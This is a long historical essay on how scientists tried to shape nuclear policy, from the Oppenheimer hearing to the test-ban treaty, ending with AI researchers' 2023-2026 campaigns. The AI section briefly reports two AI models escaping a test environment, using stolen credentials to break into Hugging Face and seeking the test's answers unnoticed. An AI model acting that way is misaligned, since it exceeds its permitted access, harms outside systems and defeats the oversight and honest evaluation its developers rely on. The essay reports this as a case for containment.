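The defence had no chance to answer Nichols's findings. On 3 June the Atomic Energy Commission refused to hear Garrison in person but let him send a written brief by 7 June. One commissioner, Joseph Campbell, thought that even this departed from the rules. Garrison devoted half of the brief to the board's four reasons (Federation of American Scientists, 1954). On 12 June Nichols sent the commissioners his findings, which were much harsher than the board's, and neither Oppenheimer nor his lawyers saw them.

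The commissioners also had to consider Congress. The chairman of its atomic energy committee, Sterling Cole, said he might hold hearings if they cleared Oppenheimer, but not if they upheld the board.

The AEC commissioners voted to deny Oppenheimer's clearance about 32 hours before his consulting contract expired. If they had waited, he would no longer have needed a clearance for his AEC work. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the commissioners, dissented because he saw no sign that Oppenheimer had ever given away a secret. Ward Evans, the only scientist on the board that had heard the case, had also dissented.

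### The case that he was a risk

Oppenheimer had much closer communist connections than most campaigners did. His wife, his brother, a former girlfriend and several of his students had all belonged to the party, and he had given money to causes through it until 1942. Security officers knew most of this in 1943, when General Groves ordered them to clear him because Groves thought the bomb project could not do without him.

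The Chevalier affair was worse. Early in 1943 Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French literature at Berkeley, told Oppenheimer that an engineer named George Eltenton could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to help, but he told nobody in authority until August. He then gave Army security officers Eltenton's name and said that an intermediary, whom he would not identify, had approached three men on the project. In December he named Chevalier to Groves and said that Chevalier had approached only Oppenheimer's brother Frank. In 1946 Oppenheimer told the FBI that he himself was the only person Chevalier had approached.

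At least two of these stories were false. When Robb asked why he had invented the three men, Oppenheimer said, "Because I was an idiot." Garrison privately guessed that Oppenheimer was trying to protect Chevalier, but was a bad liar and got tangled in his own story. Oppenheimer may also have been protecting Frank. Either motive is easy to sympathise with, but he had misled officers who were investigating a real attempt at wartime espionage. He also stayed friends with Chevalier and visited him in Paris in December 1953, a few weeks before the suspension. Eisenhower told his press secretary that this made no sense to him.

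Oppenheimer was not always straightforward in the witness chair either. He testified that his committee had not meant its opposition to the hydrogen bomb to be unqualified and permanent. Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* reports that Robb then read him the sentence he had signed saying that a super bomb "should never be produced", and that he conceded this meant opposing the whole programme, not just a crash effort. Oppenheimer had also told the board how united the committee was. Robb produced a letter that Glenn Seaborg, the absent member, had sent Oppenheimer before the meeting, saying he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

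Under Eisenhower's 1953 order on federal employees, any serious doubt counted against Oppenheimer, even if he had done no harm. Groves, who had insisted on clearing him in 1943, testified that he would not do so under the 1954 rules. The historian Barton Bernstein finds it surprising that Oppenheimer kept a high clearance for as long as he did.

Later evidence has strengthened part of this case. The board found no evidence that Oppenheimer had been a party member "in the strict sense of the word", and he always denied it. But Herken found an unpublished memoir by Gordon Griffiths, who said he had been the party's contact with a secret unit of Berkeley professors that included Oppenheimer. John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, who worked from notes on KGB files, also concluded that Oppenheimer had been a member. His biographers Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin think instead that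 he was close to the party but never submitted to its discipline. Because the group issued no cards, the difference between that and membership may have been slight. If he did join, he lied about it under oath in 1954, which would matter more to a security board than the membership itself.

The evidence that Oppenheimer was a spy is very poor. In a 1994 memoir, Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, alleged that Oppenheimer, Fermi and Szilard had knowingly helped Moscow get atomic secrets. In 1995 the FBI said it had no credible evidence of this. The KGB files that Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev used show that Soviet officers repeatedly tried and failed to recruit Oppenheimer. Sudoplatov's American co-authors, Jerrold and Leona Schecter, later published a 1944 letter in which an official told the Soviet security chief, Lavrenty Beria, that Oppenheimer had informed Soviet intelligence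 about the start of the atomic project. They concluded that he was a "facilitator". But the official had reason to impress Beria, and one letter is weak evidence against years of files recording failed attempts to recruit Oppenheimer.

### The case that he was punished for his advice

The best evidence is the board's own opinion. Gray and Morgan accepted that Oppenheimer was loyal and had not discouraged other scientists from working on the hydrogen bomb, but still counted his lack of enthusiasm for it against him. Gray wrote that an adviser on such matters must sincerely believe that the country could not have "less than the strongest possible offensive capabilities". Bundy pointed out that Eisenhower would have failed this test. The AEC majority claimed that the board had attached no importance to Oppenheimer's opinions on the hydrogen bomb, which was plainly untrue.

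Oppenheimer had also passed a review on much the same facts in 1947. The AEC's security chief, Bernard Menke, was unimpressed by the FBI's case, according to Herken's *Notes for Chapter Ten*, and the commissioners, including Strauss, voted unanimously to clear him. Evans based his dissent mainly on this clearance, arguing that Oppenheimer was less of a risk in 1954 than in 1947. Nichols later objected that the AEC knew less in 1947 than people assumed, because Groves had sent his wartime files to the FBI. But the officials who reviewed the case had heard from John Lansdale, the officer who had questioned Oppenheimer about the Chevalier affair, and Lansdale supported him. The Justice Department had also declined to prosecute over the affair, according to Herken's *Notes for Chapter Nine*.

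Oppenheimer's scientific opponents complained mainly about his advice. Lawrence, who did not testify because he was ill, jotted down the case against Oppenheimer in his diary that spring. Entries quoted in Herken's notes include "No H bomb", "No second lab" and "Denatured plutonium 1946", the last apparently referring to the plan for international control. Another complaint was that Oppenheimer had obstructed the system for detecting foreign nuclear tests. Before the hearing, an Air Force officer admitted that there was no evidence of sabotage, and Robb dropped him from the witness list.

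The charge that Oppenheimer had held back the hydrogen bomb was weak too. Bethe denied that the programme had gone more slowly than was technically feasible, in a 1952 memorandum quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The main disagreement over timing came in September 1951, when Los Alamos wanted to hold the full-scale test in November 1952 and Teller wanted it four to six months earlier.

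Strauss had a personal grudge against Oppenheimer. At a congressional committee hearing in June 1949, Oppenheimer had ridiculed Strauss's fears about exporting radioactive isotopes, saying the isotopes were less important than electronic devices but more important than vitamins. In 1954 Strauss helped direct the case against Oppenheimer and then voted on it as a judge.

Strauss also knew what the defence was planning, because the FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's telephones, overheard him talking to his lawyers, and passed on what it learned. Strauss told an agent that the taps were "most helpful" because they gave the AEC advance notice of Oppenheimer's moves. The FBI also learned from the taps that Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court justice in whom Bohr had confided, was quietly advising the defence. A few days before the hearing, William Branigan, an FBI specialist on wartime espionage at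 Berkeley, told his superiors that the taps had produced "absolutely no information of security interest". That was a good reason to stop if the purpose was to find out whether Oppenheimer was leaking secrets, but the FBI kept the taps going because Strauss asked it to.

Powerful people most likely wanted to remove Oppenheimer because of his advice, and used his past to do it. Unwelcome advice was not enough by itself to get a scientist excluded. Conant signed the same statement as Oppenheimer in 1949 and kept his clearance, and Rabi, who had called the hydrogen bomb evil, chaired the General Advisory Committee while the board was hearing Oppenheimer's case. Oppenheimer's past was not enough to exclude him in 1947 either, though the rules had become stricter by 1954 and a fair board might have refused him clearance because of the Chevalier affair alone.

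### The 2022 order

On 16 December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, whose department had taken over the AEC's nuclear work, vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules and that the failures were "material to the fairness of the proceeding". She declined to decide whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance, explaining that this would require judging witnesses and other evidence in the context of the time, which the department could not do almost 70 years later. Her order did not find the charges false or restore the clearance.

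Granholm (2022) went further in the press release, *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, than in the order. She said that more evidence had emerged of bias in the process and of Oppenheimer's loyalty and love of country. News reports that the government had "cleared" him drew more on this statement than on the order. Bernstein complained that Granholm had glossed over the evidence of party membership. That is a fair criticism of the press release, but the order did not need to settle whether Oppenheimer had been a member, because even someone who deserves to lose a clearance is entitled to a proper hearing.

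### Scientists' advice after 1954

At Los Alamos, 494 scientists, about half the scientific staff, signed a protest in June 1954 against the board's decision. They accepted that the government could choose its own advisers, but called it inexcusable to use the security system to get rid of "a loyal but unwanted consultant". They also warned that defence laboratories would find it harder to recruit good people. Some colleagues reportedly did not sign because they feared retribution.

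Teller also suffered for his testimony, because many physicists would have nothing more to do with him. After visiting Los Alamos that summer, he wrote to a friend that he had felt like Daniel in the lions' den and that Rabi was the worst of the lions (Brotherhood of the Bomb, *Notes for Chapter Eighteen*). The scientists who knew most about nuclear weapons were now split into two hostile camps, and officials could choose the camp whose advice they preferred.

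Bird and Sherwin argue that scientists learned from the case to stick to narrow technical questions, and that nobody who openly dissented from policy, as Oppenheimer had in *Foreign Affairs*, could still expect to sit on government boards. This goes a little too far. Bethe publicly called for limits on the use of the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and testified for Oppenheimer in 1954, yet the government sent him to Geneva for the test-ban talks in 1958.

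But advisers had a new reason to be careful about what they put in writing. The AEC had requested the 1949 report as secret advice, and four years later used it as evidence against Oppenheimer, who had delivered it. Gray had promised witnesses that their testimony would stay confidential, but the AEC published the transcript in June 1954.

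## Did the campaigns change policy?

Scientists could influence policy by persuading officials to consider an option, shaping its terms, or helping to win its adoption. A campaign could do well at one of these and badly at another. Oppenheimer and the State Department's other consultants wrote most of the 1946 plan for international control, but it never came into force. The physicists who campaigned over domestic control of atomic energy that year won passage of the bill they supported, but Congress added secrecy rules of the kind they had gone to Washington to prevent.

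| Campaign | Getting the option considered | Shaping the terms | Winning adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| International control, 1944–46 | Scientists raised it first, but Truman had other reasons to take it up | Strong until Baruch took over | No treaty |
| Civilian control in the United States, 1945–46 | Strong | Strong on who ran the programme, weak on secrecy | Strong |
| Nuclear test ban, 1957–63 | Shared with foreign governments and a frightened public | Strong, through the dispute over detection | Some help in the Senate |
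| Biological weapons, 1963–72 | Some, through Meselson's papers and petition | Clearest in the decision on toxins | Hard to separate from the military's lack of interest |
| Genetic engineering, 1973–76 | Strong | Strong | Strong, because scientists could stop their own experiments |

### The atomic scientists organise

Scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratories began forming local associations within weeks of Hiroshima. Groves had tried to keep them from talking to one another, but the science writer Daniel Garisto points out that the Army had gathered them at a few large sites, which gave them a ready-made network. Chicago scientists sent telegrams to Los Alamos, and scientists at Oak Ridge telephoned New York.

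In November 1945 the associations formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. It had a small Washington office and one secretary. Adam Briggle's *Federation of American Scientists* estimates that the whole movement included roughly 3,000 people, a minority of the country's scientists, although about 90 per cent of Manhattan Project scientists supported the Federation's aims.

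The Chicago group started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December. One of its founders, Eugene Rabinowitch, had helped write the Franck Report. In June 1947 the magazine put the Doomsday Clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight.

The movement's slogan, "No secret; no defense; world control!", condensed the argument of the Franck Report.

### The May-Johnson bill

The movement's first fight was over American law. On 3 October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill drafted for the War Department. It would have created a commission with very broad powers over atomic research and allowed military officers to hold its top jobs. A scientist who broke its security rules could have faced ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to Atomic Archive. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer accepted the bill, Oppenheimer with some misgivings,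 but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge thought it would keep research under the Army in peacetime.

May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October, where Groves and Vannevar Bush supported the bill. Szilard, Condon and the chemist Harold Urey were among the protesters. About thirty scientists went to Washington that autumn to lobby politicians, give interviews and explain the physics. May agreed to a second day, and TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that his committee was "flooded with scientists' protests" and had begun to overhaul the bill. The League of Women Voters, a big trade union federation and the Farm Bureau sided with the scientists, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

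Truman withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill before the end of November 1945. Brien McMahon, a new senator from Connecticut, led a special committee that spent much of November and December learning about atomic energy, with the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser. On 20 December McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control, and Truman signed a much-amended version on 1 August 1946.

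The fight over the May-Johnson bill is the strongest case of scientists changing policy by public campaigning. The scientists had important help. Senator Arthur Vandenberg delayed the bill with a procedural manoeuvre, and it was easier to attack because the War Department had not shown it to other government agencies before it reached Congress. But in early October the president supported the bill, Representative May was hurrying it along, and the country's best-known physicists had accepted it. Without the protests, Congress might well have passed it before anyone had written an alternative.

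### What the McMahon Act did

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the atomic programme to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), run by five civilian commissioners. A committee of military officers advised them, and the president could order the commission to hand over weapons to the armed forces.

McMahon's first draft had encouraged the spread of scientific information. After the Canadian spy case became public in February 1946, Congress nearly reversed this part of the bill. The final Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. This information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone outside the government. The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States was death, far harsher than the ten years that had alarmed scientists in the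 May-Johnson bill. The National WWII Museum's claim that the campaign relaxed the restrictions on sharing nuclear knowledge describes McMahon's draft better than the final Act.

The Act also barred the United States from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Britain, a partner in the wartime project, lost access to American work. In January 1947 it decided to build its own bomb, though it might have done so without the Act.

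Civilian control did not stop the United States from building more nuclear weapons or keep the military out of research. The American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology*. An account published by the Los Alamos Study Group describes how the armed forces moved into the universities while scientists were busy campaigning. Groves joked that after about six months of freedom the rebels' "feet began to itch", and almost all of them came back to government research. According to the same account, most had little choice if they wanted to remain physicists.

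### Did the victory cost them international control?

The historian Barton Bernstein argued that the fight over the domestic bill took effort away from international control. The timing supports his argument, since the fight lasted from October 1945 to July 1946, and during those months the State Department's consultants wrote their plan, Truman gave it to Baruch, and Baruch changed it. The scientists disliked Baruch's appointment, but it caught them unprepared and they had no effective response. The Federation's few staff had other distractions too. According to Gregg Herken's notes for *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, William Higinbotham, who ran the Washington office, secretly met FBI agents every week to brief them on an allied group, hoping to forestall suspicion.

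The scientists who lobbied against the May-Johnson bill also argued for world control of atomic energy, and they saw the two causes as compatible. They thought a military commission would lead other countries to think that the United States regarded atomic energy as a weapon. Congress also provided that any later international agreement would override conflicting parts of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Oppenheimer, who had the most influence on the international plan, took little part in the campaign against the bill.

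Bernstein is probably right that the domestic fight used up the scientists' time and energy, but it is much less likely that this decided the outcome at the United Nations. With more time they might have defended the original plan against Baruch, but that plan, like Baruch's, required Stalin to admit foreign managers and surveyors. The best test would be whether the Federation's correspondence from March to June 1946 shows that members proposed a campaign against Baruch's changes and dropped it for lack of people.

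### Who persuaded Truman to negotiate

In *Our History*, the Federation of American Scientists says it influenced the American position on international control at the United Nations. Briggle is more cautious, giving the Federation "at least a minor role" and calling its effect difficult to assess.

Truman announced that he would open talks with Britain and Canada in the message to Congress that called for a law on atomic energy. Most of his cabinet opposed international control. In *The Politics of Failure*, a doctoral thesis on public opinion and arms control, Graham (1989) finds no record of senior officials mentioning pressure from campaign groups when they discussed the subject. He attributes Truman's decision to American public opinion and to the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, who was pressing for talks.

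Graham's evidence that public opinion influenced this decision is weak. Truman sent the message on 3 October 1945, but the surveys Graham cites as showing strong public support date from December and the following March. They may help explain why Truman continued, and why Secretary of State Byrnes, who once had a confidential poll done within 24 hours, became more willing to negotiate.

In Graham's account, scientists also had an earlier and less direct influence. Bohr and others had lobbied the senior scientists in government during the war. Bush and Conant then studied international control in detail, and their work impressed Secretary of War Stimson, who brought the idea to the cabinet in September 1945. If this account is right, private advice did more than the public movement to get international control considered, since the Federation did not yet exist.

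### The polls of 1945

Jackson (1946), in *The Quarter's Polls*, collected the results that American pollsters published that autumn. The dates in the table are those of publication.

| Date and pollster | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October, Gallup | What is the most important problem facing the country in the next year? | Jobs 42%; strikes and labour troubles 32%; controlling the atomic bomb 2% |
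| 27 October, Gallup | Should the UN Security Council control "the secret of making atomic bombs", or should the United States "keep this secret to itself"? | UN 17%; United States 71%; no opinion 12% |
| 27 October, Gallup | Can the United States keep the secret, or will other nations develop atomic bombs? | Can keep it 22%; others will develop bombs 65%; no opinion 13% |
| 24 November, National Opinion Research Center | Should the country rely more on making better atomic bombs than anyone else, or on the world organization to prevent any country from using them? | Better bombs 43%; world organization 48%; undecided 9% |
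| 30 November, *Fortune* | How long will another country need to develop a bomb "if we don't give them any help at all"? | Five years or less 65.6%; longer 11.7%; never 4.5%; don't know 18.2% |
| 1 December, National Opinion Research Center | If the world organization tries to stop the use of atomic bombs, which method has the best chance? | A world government that bans the bomb and has a "world-wide FBI" 54%; a world police force with its own bombs 31%; undecided 15% |

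Seven in ten Americans wanted to keep the secret of the atomic bomb, although nearly two-thirds thought the country would be unable to. Only 17 per cent wanted to put it under the Security Council, yet 48 per cent would rather rely on the world organization than on better bombs. In another October poll, cited in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 67 per cent wanted the leading countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war.

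The wording explains some of this. Asking about "the secret" suggests that the United States owns something valuable and may give it away, while preventing the use of bombs sounds like a goal for which everyone gives something up. The December question also opened with the premise that the world organization would try to stop the bomb. People who disliked this idea could still choose the method they thought more likely to work, so the 54 per cent did not all want a world government.

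Either side could quote a poll in its favour, but Graham argues that Baruch and other opponents of the original plan understood public opinion much better than the scientists did. Opponents told reporters that the scientists wanted to share the secret, and the scientists had to keep explaining that they did not. The scientists also disagreed with the public on the more basic question of whether to use the bomb. According to Gallup (2005), 85 per cent of Americans approved of using the bomb in August 1945. In an informal poll of Chicago scientists before Hiroshima, only 15 per cent wanted to use it in whatever way would bring about Japan's surrender. The gap is very large, although the two results are not strictly comparable because the scientists answered before anyone knew that the war was about to end.

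Interviewers asked the public about the bomb again in June and August 1946. Eberhart (1947) reported in the *Bulletin* that 98 per cent of people had heard of it, but a third could not say even roughly what the United Nations was for. Her findings give a fair indication of how far the public accepted the movement's slogan. Most people who gave an opinion accepted that other countries would soon have the bomb. Only a quarter said there was no defence against it, while well over a third expected American scientists to invent one in time. Most of those who knew of the United Nations opposed giving it control of the bomb, usually because they thought this meant handing the secret to foreigners.

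Eberhart found that many people understood the danger of the bomb but left the matter to the authorities, instead of demanding international control as the scientists had hoped. Half of the respondents said they were not worried at all. One knew that the bomb could destroy cities but said, "I let the government worry about it."

### Were the scientists naive?

Politicians and diplomats often thought the scientists were naive. In spring 1945 Szilard tried to reach Truman through political contacts in Kansas City, and Truman sent him to Byrnes. Graham writes that Szilard and his colleagues came to think policymakers knew none of the relevant facts, while Byrnes decided that scientists were naive and arrogant. After Oppenheimer told Truman in October that he had blood on his own hands, Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist". George Kennan, the diplomat who had warned Washington about Soviet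 expansion, met some of the campaigners in 1946 and reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens".

The usual reply is that the scientists were right about the most important practical question, how long the American monopoly would last. The Franck committee's forecast of three or four years was close, while Groves had predicted twenty. Most people in the *Fortune* poll said five years or less, so the public also did better than Groves. Eberhart thought that experts' forecasts had reached a wide audience, so the scientists may deserve some of the credit for the public's estimate.

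The forecast shows that the scientists understood industry and physics, but Kennan was criticizing their politics. He was closer to the truth about the Soviet Union than they were, because Stalin was building a bomb and would not accept the inspection they wanted. In Congress, though, the campaigners were politically capable. They found allies, won over a senator and defeated a bill backed by the War Department. They were much worse at learning why the public resisted international control, although newspapers had published the polls.

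### Inside advice and public campaigning on the test ban

In the 1950s scientists worked for a test ban in public and inside government. They informed the public about fallout through Pauling's petition and the St Louis tooth survey. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Eisenhower gave his science advisers a "new base" in the White House, as Jacobson and Stein call it in their study of the test-ban talks. Until then he had heard mostly from Strauss, Teller and Lawrence, who wanted to keep testing. The new advisers told him in spring 1958 that a ban would benefit the country, and he proposed the technical talks that brought experts to Geneva.

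Most writers on the 1963 treaty attribute it to public alarm about fallout. Graham disagrees, because Americans treated stopping American tests and signing an agreement with the Soviet Union as separate questions. Across all the surveys from 1946 to 1963, an average of 60 per cent wanted American tests to continue and 28 per cent opposed them. In April 1954, weeks after fallout from an American test had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, 71 per cent still wanted to go ahead with hydrogen bomb tests. Yet a ban that also bound the Soviet Union had solid support.

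Graham therefore thinks that campaigners who pressed the United States to stop testing on its own hid the support for a treaty. He even holds them indirectly responsible for the treaty's failure to cover underground tests. That goes too far, because Pauling's petition asked for an international agreement, which was the popular position. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth offers a simpler explanation, that the treaty was limited because the two governments could not agree in 1959 on how to detect small underground explosions. Scientists inside government had great influence on this question, and those who found weaknesses in the detection system made a complete ban harder to get.

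Scholars give different accounts of how scientists influenced policy. Emanuel Adler, in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), stresses the role of a small group of American experts who developed the theory of arms control in the late 1950s and took it into Kennedy's administration. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), looks at contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, including the Pugwash meetings. He argues that few people in the Soviet Union could reach the leader, but an idea the leader liked could quickly become policy. American scientists and their opponents could both reach many more officials and politicians.

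Paul Rubinson takes a less favorable view of advising from inside government. In *Redefining Science* (2016), he argues that the government included scientists who raised technical objections and marginalized those, like Pauling, who raised moral ones. Kelly Moore, in *Disrupting Science* (2008), describes how groups such as the St Louis committee gave citizens the facts about fallout and left them to draw their own conclusions about policy.

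The test ban fits parts of all four accounts. Scientists advising the government did more than those outside it to settle the terms, because negotiators needed to know what instruments could detect. But the advisers could not make Eisenhower want a second opinion. The Soviet satellite and the worldwide outcry over fallout gave him reasons to seek one, and outside scientists had contributed to that outcry. The evidence on private contacts is thinner. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), introducing a collection of studies on Pugwash, write that historians know "remarkably little" about the impact of such groups.

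### Why the treaty came in 1963

In April 1959, Eisenhower offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests that would still allow underground ones. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made similar offers in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev turned them all down, then accepted in July 1963. Fear of fallout was already widespread in 1959, so it cannot easily explain why he changed his mind.

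The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 may have frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into wanting an agreement. Khrushchev offered a few inspections that December, but he waited another seven months before giving up on a complete ban. His quarrel with China fits the timing more closely, because Soviet talks with a Chinese delegation were breaking down in Moscow while the treaty was being negotiated there. Both superpowers had also just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so they had less to lose by stopping. France and China had not done so, and they refused to sign although they had the same evidence about fallout.

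Scientists may still have helped Khrushchev decide. Sakharov recalled that in 1962 he took a colleague's proposal for a test ban that exempted underground tests to the minister who ran the Soviet bomb programme, who promised to pass it on. Soviet papers from the first half of 1963 could show whether Khrushchev discussed that proposal or anything from Pugwash before he changed his mind. If the papers mention only China, Cuba and the latest test results, the scientists probably supplied a convenient option that he chose for other reasons.

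Graham found that Kennedy had decided to negotiate a limited treaty before he learned how popular one would be. Public opinion may therefore have mattered more in the Senate, which approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Other scientists publicly answered Teller's objections, but Kennedy also had to promise the Joint Chiefs of Staff a vigorous programme of underground tests. Without that promise, he might have lost their support and, as a result, some senators' votes.

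### Later arms control

The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is stronger evidence for Adler and Evangelista. From 1964, American scientists argued at Pugwash meetings that such defences would only lead the other side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this reasoning when American leaders put it to him in 1967, but his government signed the treaty five years later. Scientists also campaigned publicly against an American system, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping it. But the Soviet government also wanted the treaty because it feared that the United States would build the better defence.

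Good inside advice was not enough to secure US ratification of the ban on all nuclear tests. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* describes how seismologists rebutted the claim that a state could hide big tests in large cavities. In 1995 JASON, a group of senior scientists who advise the US government, found no technical reason for the United States to refuse a permanent ban, provided it could withdraw in an emergency. President Clinton signed the treaty the next year, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

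## Do the precedents hold for artificial intelligence?

The first big campaign by AI scientists resembled the biologists' pause of 1974. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped make such systems possible, but no leading laboratory stopped.

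By October 2026, Bengio and about 400 other researchers were asking for a less dramatic measure, an international body to set standards for containing AI systems and keep a record of escapes. AI scientists had earlier proposed registration, inspection and outright prohibition.

### What the scientists asked for

In May 2023 hundreds of experts and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which proposed no remedy. The organisers kept it short to make it easier for experts to voice their gravest fears, according to AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*. Later that year TIME reported more specific demands from 24 experts, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research money on safe and ethical use, and they wanted national and international standards.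 The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* describes a joint statement in which Chinese and Western scientists called on governments to require registration of models above a set level of capability, including copies that anyone can download.

In September 2024 scientists proposed an international body to ensure that states adopted registration, disclosure and "tripwires", or warning signs agreed in advance, according to Fortune (2024). In 2025 about 200 experts called for international rules against the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, such as a system copying itself without human help. They suggested starting with drafts by governments and ending with a binding treaty, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*.

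That October Bengio and Hinton joined a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. CyberScoop reports that the ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, to Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Nolan (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* that the Future of Life Institute's own poll found that the public generally agreed. The polls of 1945 are a reason for caution about this result, because people's answers about the atomic bomb changed a good deal with the wording of the questions.

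In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. The models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). They were looking for the answers to the security test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

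Soon afterwards, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to do it together. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the text and includes a rough count showing that nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with about 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, complained that the letter played down the danger. He argued that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers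 disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

In September more than 100 experts called for independent oversight of the leading companies, according to *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). On 13 October, 420 researchers published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They came from 34 countries, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), and one was a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

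They made three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, test or use AI capable of hacking should contain it securely, and at first should disconnect it from the internet.
- Governments and experts should set up an international body to write standards for systems that do need a connection, and to record containment failures.
- Organisations must report security incidents involving such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

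In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, Riehl (2026) calls this body a "regulator", a stronger word than the signatories used. They did not ask for it to license models, enter laboratories or punish anyone, and they did not say who would force a company to report. The Hugging Face breach also shows a gap in the idea, because a company cannot report an escape it has not noticed.

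### The case against a new body

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Hinton, but he did not sign. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blames the recent incidents on leaky test environments. That report draws on an interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), in which he also called Amodei deluded.

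LeCun's explanation of the incidents may well be right, but it is a weak objection to the letter. The signatories acknowledged that the escapes could be seen as ordinary security lapses, and they recommended stronger containment partly for that reason. His explanation does more to weaken the argument for pacing. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so no system will suddenly become able to dominate people. He added that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Jets are safe partly because authorities certify each design and investigators publish what they learn from crashes, under standards that countries agree on through a UN agency. The letter's signatories were asking for similar arrangements for AI.

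Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and that fear of it is harming technology, young people and whole countries. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang is right that no record of past cases supports the figure, but governments have to decide what to do about a new danger before such a record exists, as they did with fallout and recombinant DNA.

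Some officials think existing law is enough. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act could deal with rogue systems. The act is binding, unlike most company promises, but the EU cannot by itself regulate an American company's test that harms only Americans. A new international body would have a more basic problem if the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, declined to join.

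### What governments and companies have done

In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House. They promised voluntary safety measures, but Reuters notes that the accord had no formal means of enforcement. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor may find problems that a company's own staff have missed, but another government has no particular reason to trust an auditor chosen by the company.

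The United Nations took up the subject in the same month as the accord. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. This account comes from *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute and wants much tougher measures, including licences and criminal liability for executives.

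Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models and receive reports of incidents. This would be much closer to a regulator than the body described in the scientists' letter. Governments can block even voluntary inspection. The Trump administration did not let American laboratories give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety tests until 11 October.

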